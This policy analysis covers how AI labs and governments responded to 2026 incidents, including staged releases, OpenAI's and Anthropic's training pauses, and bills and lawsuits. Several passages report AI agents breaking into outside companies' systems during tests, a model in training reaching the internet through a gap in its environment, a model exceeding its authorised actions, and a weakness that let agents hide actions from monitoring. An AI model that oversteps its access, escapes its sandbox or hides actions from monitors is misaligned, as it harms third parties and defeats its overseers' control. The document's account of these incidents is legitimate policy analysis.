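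Government pressure is the third possible explanation, and the only one with a direct record of officials deciding who got a rival's model. The administration approved the first partners for GPT-5.6, and within days of the launch it approved the return of Mythos 5. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on June 2, so officials were interested before the Fable 5 affair. Any developer that launched a model after June 12 had another reason to release it in stages.

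The release of GPT-5.5 helps to separate these explanations. In April OpenAI knew of Anthropic's example and had a model of similar ability, but it chose a general release. By September it had a stronger model that had crossed OpenAI's own threshold, and it had seen the government shut down a competitor's product. Both changes seem more likely to have influenced OpenAI than an example it had already declined to follow. Anthropic's contribution was probably to show that a company could sell a powerful model in two versions and keep most of its customers.

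A developer also gives up less with staged access than by stopping. It still earns money from its partners, sells the safer version to everyone else and uses the full model in its own research. Anthropic kept the arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI planned to open Astra to ChatGPT's paying subscribers within days of its first release. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. As far as the public record shows, none of these companies built its next model more slowly because of the Mythos hold or the Fable 5 shutdown. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

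Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview rates a 2 on the response scale because OpenAI and Google later used the same safeguard. If only the first weeks counted, it would rate a 0, because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. A 3 requires a rival to have held back a comparable product because of Anthropic, and OpenAI held back only some of Astra's functions. Google's temporary limits on Argon come closer to a 3, but nothing links them to the Mythos decision.

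Fable 5 rates a 1 because the companies drafting a severity scale had agreed to work on a standard but had not yet adopted one. The grade could rise to a 3, for a short hold on a comparable model, if the government insisted on the limited launch of GPT-5.6 because of what had happened with Fable 5. In that case, officials would have caused the spread by ordering one company to stop and then controlling the next company's launch.

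## OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, July to December 2026

Anthropic kept building its next model while it held Mythos Preview back, so rivals had no pause in development to copy. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer and postponed its next large run in the autumn. The two companies compete for the same customers and both announced what they were doing, so each could respond to the other. These events are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether one lab's stop leads another to stop, although each stop was partial and lasted weeks at most.

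### July and August: breaches and the first pauses

After disclosing on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing what its other agents had done.

OpenAI's first pause, on August 7, was narrow. Early tests of a coming model, Astra, had left the company unable to rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk, so it stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. That same day, Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", adding "But hopefully not too long", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) also quoted him as saying that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". A rival reading this would have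 expected Astra on the market within weeks and had no reason to think that OpenAI was giving up its competitive position.

On August 18, OpenAI announced the larger pause, in which it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards whatever succeeded. The pause covered the training that prepares models for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on August 28, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, added that the company was moving resources towards safety. The two reasons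 OpenAI gave concerned its own models, so the pause can be explained without any rival's conduct.

Anthropic had disclosed its own three breaches on July 30. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, making it the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, stopped work on new features, and gave its pretraining researchers security work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

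Anthropic's pause does not appear to have been a response to OpenAI's. Anthropic described its pause on August 31, thirteen days after OpenAI announced its own, but the pause had already lasted several weeks by then, so it must have begun at about the start of August, before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic also attributed it to its own incidents. OpenAI did influence the decision indirectly, because its disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its records, and the breaches Anthropic found led it to pause. Had Anthropic found nothing, it would presumably have carried on training.

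Meta and Google also had breaches, but neither is known to have paused training over them. Meta said on August 5 that its Muse model had broken into another company during a security test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Google reported on September 18, more than eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, also during tests. It did so after the Wall Street Journal had asked about the matter, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google may have been slow to look, or it may have looked quickly and kept quiet, but in either case OpenAI's openness did not lead it to respond as promptly as Anthropic had.

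### The letter from staff

In the summer of 2026, a number of AI researchers, including staff at the leading labs, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter warning that AI might develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this passage to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when he demanded that they pause.

The signatories wanted the labs to gain the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In statements he collects there, Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the present one. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes of a car, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine on the back of it.

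Others who signed were more worried. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at 40%, though he called the number very approximate. He wanted to use the extra time to develop better methods of seeing what goes on inside models and to set up a well-funded system of outside auditors. Staff who think this way are unlikely to accept "our rivals won't stop" as reason enough to keep going, and a lab can't easily replace them.

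In the debate around the letter, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that the labs were not in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the situation was so dangerous that nobody at a frontier lab should be working to make models more capable, and that each person or lab that stopped would make stopping "easier and more peer-compatible" for the rest. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, saw the incentives almost the opposite way. He wrote that the companies closest to automating AI research say they are unprepared for what would follow, yet feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. He proposed an industry agreement to coordinate slowdowns.

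Irving claimed that stopping alone is already the rational choice, though he said this depends on how dangerous the situation is. In the two-lab example, this is the case where L, the loss from a catastrophe, is above 80 and a lab should stop whatever its rival does. He also claimed that one stop makes the next easier, which is more about people than payoffs. A researcher who wants to quit, or a manager who wants to delay a run, can argue for it more easily if somebody at a competing lab has just done the same. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree with Irving that labs should already stop, but said he was much less confident in his disagreement than two weeks before. He also expected that one lab pausing alone would make coordination far easier.

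The signatories had some success, at least in changing how the companies talked. At the start of September, Axios wrote that the companies had settled on the "more anodyne term 'pacing'". It listed steps OpenAI and Anthropic were taking, such as releasing models to selected partners first and pausing some training, and concluded that "neither is stopping". No lab has said that it delayed a model because of the letter.

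### September: agreement, and a second pause at OpenAI

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting its largest training run. The launch came about four weeks after the "a little longer" statement.

On September 9 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that labs might need to slow down as AI took over more of the research and became harder to monitor, as Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reported. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. According to Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, he proposed three steps:

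1. AI companies would take in outside evaluators to check that the work was proceeding responsibly.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into the effort.

Altman agreed with him that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that labs should let outside evaluators in, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The news agency ANI reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

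Companies could agree with Amodei without committing to much, because his second step asks them to slow down together, so a promise to do it applied only if the others joined. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, letting in outside evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had started work there, with access similar to an employee's, and that the accord the White House reached with AI companies in September recommended similar steps. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, the only part of the essay that a rival adopted as policy. Outside evaluators see more of what a lab does but don't slow it down. Altman's own chief scientist had said earlier that week that labs might have to slow down, so Altman didn't need Amodei to persuade him of that.

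On September 20, eight days after the essay, OpenAI had another incident, in which a model in training got limited access to the internet that its test environment should have prevented. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report from a Beijing news site, gives OpenAI's account. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff were reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it went further than in August and paused training, evaluation and any work in which its most capable models use tools. It also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened. ChatGPT and the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models ran as usual.

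The public learned of the pause on September 25. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to how OpenAI's agents had behaved towards US government websites and described it as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI attributed the pause to the incident of September 20. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its own models had done.

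On October 1, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a pause that lasted 11 days, according to the company, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used teams of its own agents to look for ways out of their test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut the environments off from the internet.

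The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23. For 22 days, a competitor relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought it was still paused. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about rivals learning late that a firm has stopped, but learning late that it has restarted causes a similar problem. If competitors expect a company to resume without telling them, they will give its next pause less weight from the first day.

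During OpenAI's pause, its rivals kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, and the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp reported that it was better than GPT-6 Astra in some areas. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later. Both companies must have planned these launches well before they heard about the pause, and they would have had only days to change them in response. Google did restrict access to Argon at first, but it might have done so anyway.

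### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

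OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to sell. Unlike Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview, this one had no reported programme for selected partners. OpenAI has not ruled out a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so OpenAI lost the improvement from one version to the next. This was still a sacrifice for a company whose main competitor had launched a new model that same day.

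It is also the only decision in these months for which the reported reasons include the concerns of a lab's own staff. Employees probably had more influence here than through the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, because they could point to a particular model's test results a few weeks before its launch.

No rival is known to have withheld a comparable model in response, and rivals had little apparent reason to. OpenAI objected to how its own model behaved and gave no public reason to think that Claude or Gemini would behave the same way. Competitors could test their own models for the same fault, and Anthropic had shown in July that it was willing to do this kind of search. It has not announced results from any such search in the autumn.

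### October and November: rivals keep releasing

Google released more Gemini 4 models during the autumn, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI was tightening its own rules. By mid-November OpenAI required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as well as "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for the next stage. It had also decided that frontier models should train with no live connection to the internet. The company wrote that these requirements slow its releases.

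Outside reviewers found flaws in the new safeguards. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes, The Straits Times reported. A pause that produces better safeguards has some value even if nobody copies it, but a rival deciding whether to copy it would want to know that the safeguards work.

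In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. It also wrote that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A lab in an assurance game would be expected to write this if it couldn't tell whether the others were being careful too, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma might write the same thing to slow its rivals down. OpenAI had already paused before it complained, which counts in its favour.

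### Anthropic's delay

Earlier the same day, Amodei had published the second part of his essay, in which he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. Anthropic kept selling its existing Claude models.

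Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable, Lotz reported. He described this as a small experiment with speed limits on AI systems that improve AI.

He firmly denied that the delay was caused by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. If he is right, the delay differs from every earlier pause in the sequence, and Anthropic is the only developer in these months that slowed its training without first having an incident or a credible concern about one.

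OpenAI's essay appeared later that day under the names of Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and for shared standards that every developer would have to meet. They reported no new pause. OpenAI could hardly have written the essay in an afternoon, so it can't have been purely a reaction to the delay, although OpenAI may have timed it to appear with Amodei's.

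No other frontier developer is known to have postponed a training run in the first days of December, but it is too early to conclude much from that. A company that wanted to follow would need to decide which run to delay, and might well announce the delay only afterward, as Anthropic did.

### How much six weeks is worth

The main objection to the delay is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether it might be "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, because labs need computing power for both stages, and a gap between two large pretraining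 runs looks the same from outside whether the company planned it for safety or for convenience.

Another commenter answered that Amodei had been so public about the pause that faking it would be an "egregious move" and somebody would blow the whistle. I find this fairly persuasive, because Anthropic moved over a hundred people to other work, and they would know whether their old run had continued.

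Anthropic's outside evaluators could in principle confirm the delay too, since their access is similar to an employee's, but neither they nor Anthropic has said that the evaluators will report on it.

OpenAI has offered a rough way to check such claims. It now publishes its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which improves mainly through pretraining. If every lab did the same, a long period without improvement would suggest that a lab had paused. But OpenAI's figures alone can't show what its competitors are doing, and a lab could withhold its latest result.

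Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. Against a Chinese developer six to twelve months behind, it is between 12% and 23%. These are upper limits, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the company could make up some of the time before the run ends. But short leads also weaken Amodei's argument, because a rival that doesn't slow down gains a lot from his delay.

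Products kept shipping, and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. Whether this matters depends on the source of the danger. The breaches that came to light in the summer happened while companies were testing models. Delaying stronger models therefore addresses that risk even if the current ones stay on sale, but it does nothing about misuse by customers.

The stock market is little help in judging the cost. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, KTVU reported. Its August pause in training evidently did not put investors off, but the essay came eleven days after the sale. If Anthropic had already described the delay in its filing for the sale, some of the essay was not new, but the delay would be more believable because shareholders can sue over false statements in such a filing.

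### Own incidents and rivals' examples

| Step in 2026 | What prompted it | What other developers did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses the breach, July 21 | Its own incident | Anthropic searched its records and stopped cyber tests, then paused some training over what it found | 2, or 4 if Anthropic's pause counts |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Its own incident and its tests of Astra | No pause known to have followed from it | 0 |
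| Amodei calls for pacing, September 12 | Worry about the speed of progress | Altman and Musk agreed, and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators | 1, or 2 for the evaluators |
| OpenAI pauses again, September 20 | Its own incident | Anthropic and Google launched models | 0 |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Its own tests and its researchers' concerns | No comparable hold known | 0 |
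| Anthropic delays pretraining, disclosed November 30 | No incident, according to Amodei | OpenAI published its call for limits | 1 at most, so far |

The highest grade in the table, a 4, went to a disclosure rather than a stop, and only because Anthropic then found breaches of its own. Meta's delay of Muse might have earned a 3, but Meta had its own breach to worry about, and Zuckerberg did not attribute the delay to a rival's example.

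Anthropic's autumn delay is the best candidate for a case of one lab slowing down because another did. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought the delay made sense partly because OpenAI had already had to slow down by about as much that autumn, and partly because Chinese developers were falling behind. He used invented odds to reconstruct Anthropic's reasoning. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. A lab that reasons this way can justify slowing down only when its rivals have slowed down too. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about three and a half weeks, so "about as much" is generous, but they did mean that a delay put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have in the spring.

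If OpenAI's pauses contributed to Anthropic's decision to delay, they deserve a 4, and one lab's restraint spread to its closest rival. Amodei does not mention the pauses as a reason, but he might leave them out even if they were, since a company gets more credit for a delay it chose freely. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but also with Amodei's account that Anthropic reviewed its security and alignment before a large run and found them short of the standard it wanted.

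## What governments did after ChatGPT, Grok and the 2026 agent breaches

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses left every other developer free to carry on. A government can stop other developers too, so an incident that prompts a government to act could have wider effects than one that prompts only a competitor to act. But a government may act against one product, a class of products or uses, or the training of new models. Three episodes since 2023 show which of these governments have chosen: Italy's block on ChatGPT, the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, and the break-ins by AI agents that companies began to disclose in July 2026.

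### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, nine days after the date on the open letter asking for a pause, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable there. The Garante was not worried about the dangers that the letter described. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and gave four main grounds:

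- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no legal basis for gathering personal data in bulk to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante also mentioned a leak on March 20 that had exposed some users' conversation titles and subscribers' payment details.

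The objection to OpenAI's training data could have restricted model development. If OpenAI had no right to use the data, it arguably had no right to train on them, and rivals that had collected web text in the same way had the same problem. But in April the Garante set conditions that OpenAI could meet without changing its models. The company had to publish a clear privacy notice, let people correct or delete false information and object to the use of their data, ask users' ages, and plan a proper age check. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as justification for the training, and rely instead on consent or "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground that lets a company use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on people.

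ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after the block. OpenAI did not have to retrain or delete anything. The Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, and the company contested the fine.

No other European regulator blocked ChatGPT. Spain's regulator opened a preliminary investigation, France's looked into complaints, and several German authorities sent OpenAI questions. The European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate, set up a task force. Ireland's commissioner, Helen Dixon, warned against rushing into bans that would not stand up.

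Italy's block of ChatGPT may have affected Google more than it affected other regulators. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, it left out the European Union. In June the Irish regulator said that Google had not yet given it a detailed briefing or a privacy assessment, and Google postponed the European launch, Politico reported. Bard arrived in the EU in mid-July with extra privacy controls. Google never said that the Italian block was the reason, and it would have needed to satisfy the GDPR anyway. Still, Italy's regulator had just kept a competitor's product off the market for a month under the same law.

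The block scores a 3 on the response scale, within the EU and for about two months, if it caused the delay. Otherwise it scores a 1, for the questions and the task force.

### Grok and the ban on one use

Governments acted faster and in greater numbers against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. Around the start of 2026, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak.

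Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within a week. X had first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, which did not protect the people whose photos were edited. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the company gave them assurances.

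Other governments investigated under existing laws. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal inquiry under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. California's attorney general began an investigation, and French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February.

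After the Grok scandal, the European Union also banned AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and the member states added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package amending the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the law. The package entered into force on July 27, the National Law Review reported that month, and the ban applies from December 2, 2026.

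The ban was a response to one product, but it covers every developer that sells in the EU, including those whose image tools had caused no scandal. Developers may still train image models of any size, as long as they do not offer them for the banned purposes. In the same vote, European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

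Grok scores a 5 for that one use because the EU's rule is binding on all developers, though only in the EU. The local bans on police facial recognition did not bind developers. Grok scores a 0 on development because neither xAI nor any other developer had to stop training anything.

### Inquiries into the agent breaches

Governments' response to the breaches disclosed from July 2026 has been much broader but has so far had much less legal effect. The US response began with inquiries. Axios reported in September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had opened one into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of that month, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating the labs.

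In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that a source told Axios the commission also plans to seek testimony from top executives. That same week, at least eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

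The FTC has announced no findings. It is examining whether companies misled or harmed consumers. If it finds that they did, it could probably order better safeguards or more honest marketing, but a limit on training would be much harder to justify.

In October, House Democrats sent their own requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their tools did things the designers had not intended, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. They also asked to be told of new incidents within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. As the minority party, they could not compel answers, but from January they will control the committees and can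 issue subpoenas.

Australia opened an inquiry after unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The European Union sent requests for information. Neither has restricted a model so far. The European Commission could go further, because since August 2026 the AI Act has let it fine the makers of general-purpose models and, in serious cases, require them to withdraw a model.

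### Florida asks a judge to stop OpenAI

Only one government has gone to court to limit the development of AI models. On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge for a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. The request is part of a lawsuit he filed in June, after prosecutors reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of the 2025 shootings at Florida State University. Uthmeier also wants to keep ChatGPT from minors in the state and to stop OpenAI from describing it as safe, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

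Uthmeier based much of the argument in his motion on statements by OpenAI's own people. He quoted Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans could control them. He also quoted Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, a new board member who saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" and that Florida was doing so. A lab that explains why it stopped may help a government to act, but it also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, as other companies' lawyers have probably noticed.

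In reply, OpenAI cited its September pause and said the rules should cover the whole industry. It ended the pause by its own decision three days after Uthmeier filed. A pause can weaken the case for outside control, because a judge or legislator may see less urgency once the company has stopped by itself.

The request also has legal weaknesses. Uthmeier relies on a Florida law against unfair business practices, which lets judges issue orders "effective throughout the state". *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, in Tom's Hardware, doubts that such an order could reach model development elsewhere. OpenAI lost one procedural fight when a federal judge returned the case to state court. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, described the request as still pending later in the autumn, and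 no ruling has become public since. Even if Uthmeier won everything he asked for, Google and Anthropic could continue developing new models.

### The White House accord and Trump's refusal to slow down

President Trump has rejected any slowdown. On September 14, two days after Amodei called for one, he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

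Three days later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the force, so he is helping to promote the industry while his agency investigates the labs.

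An outside auditor can find problems that a company would rather overlook, and the accord includes Meta, whose chief executive had said an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. But the signatories did not agree to delay or withhold anything, and a company that breaks its promises faces only embarrassment.

Trump's refusal does not extend to individual products. In June his administration had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 over a weakness in that model, but it left every comparable model on sale, much as Italy did with ChatGPT.

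### What the bills in Congress would reach

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most directly concerned with shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

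Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

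But the bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. So the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it, or the breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google, which also happened during tests. Where it did apply, the government would order one company to stop one system, and rivals with similar systems could continue unless they received orders too.

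The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would go further. Independent organisations licensed by the government would audit large developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, but only if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reported. The power would apply to only one company at a time.

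Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a general stop in a bill they announced on September 3 and published later that month. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy them. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

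Several current employees of AI companies, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety department, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. TheWrap reported that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, called the bill a "profound mistake", arguing that China would not stop when the United States did.

| US measure | What it reaches | Position in early December 2026 |
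|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls at six companies | Signed, but voluntary |
| FTC investigation | Possible harm to consumers | Document demands outstanding, no findings announced |
| Florida's request | Development at OpenAI | No public ruling |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Very large systems already on sale | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, including their development in an emergency | Trahan is rewriting it |
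| Sanders–Casar bill | All advanced development | No vote, and no realistic chance before January |

Congress has passed nothing in response to the breaches. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and Lieu wants his bill passed before then.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires frontier AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York has a similar safety law. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up implementation of a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

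But Gomez and colleagues found that most reporting duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Harm isn't required for reporting when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls. A breach that exposed another company's data and hurt nobody might not have to be reported, even if the model's behaviour was alarming.

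### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

The new majority is not united on what to do. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote the day after the election that a pause on advanced AI development should top the agenda on the first day, and that Casar agreed. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate, named electricity bills among his priorities, because data centres are driving up demand for power. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI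 to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

In late November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. Reactions to the news split in a similar way. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators, of whom only Sanders called for a halt. He asked Congress to pause advanced development immediately, while Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for safeguards and independent examiners in the companies.

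Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act may be the bill most likely to become law. Lau and colleagues write that she would extend its audits and disclosure rules to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Doing so would make the bill stronger on AI development but lose it Republican support. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, which should help his bill. He is also drafting another on testing and audits.

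### Why Grok led to a law and the breaches did not

Grok's victims were easy to identify because each picture showed a particular woman or child, who could complain to the police or a reporter. Regulators already had power over illegal images and the platforms that spread them, and xAI could solve most of the problem by disabling one kind of edit. Italy was in a similar position with ChatGPT. Its citizens' data had leaked, the GDPR gave the Garante authority over the leak, and OpenAI could comply by adding notices, forms and a question about age.

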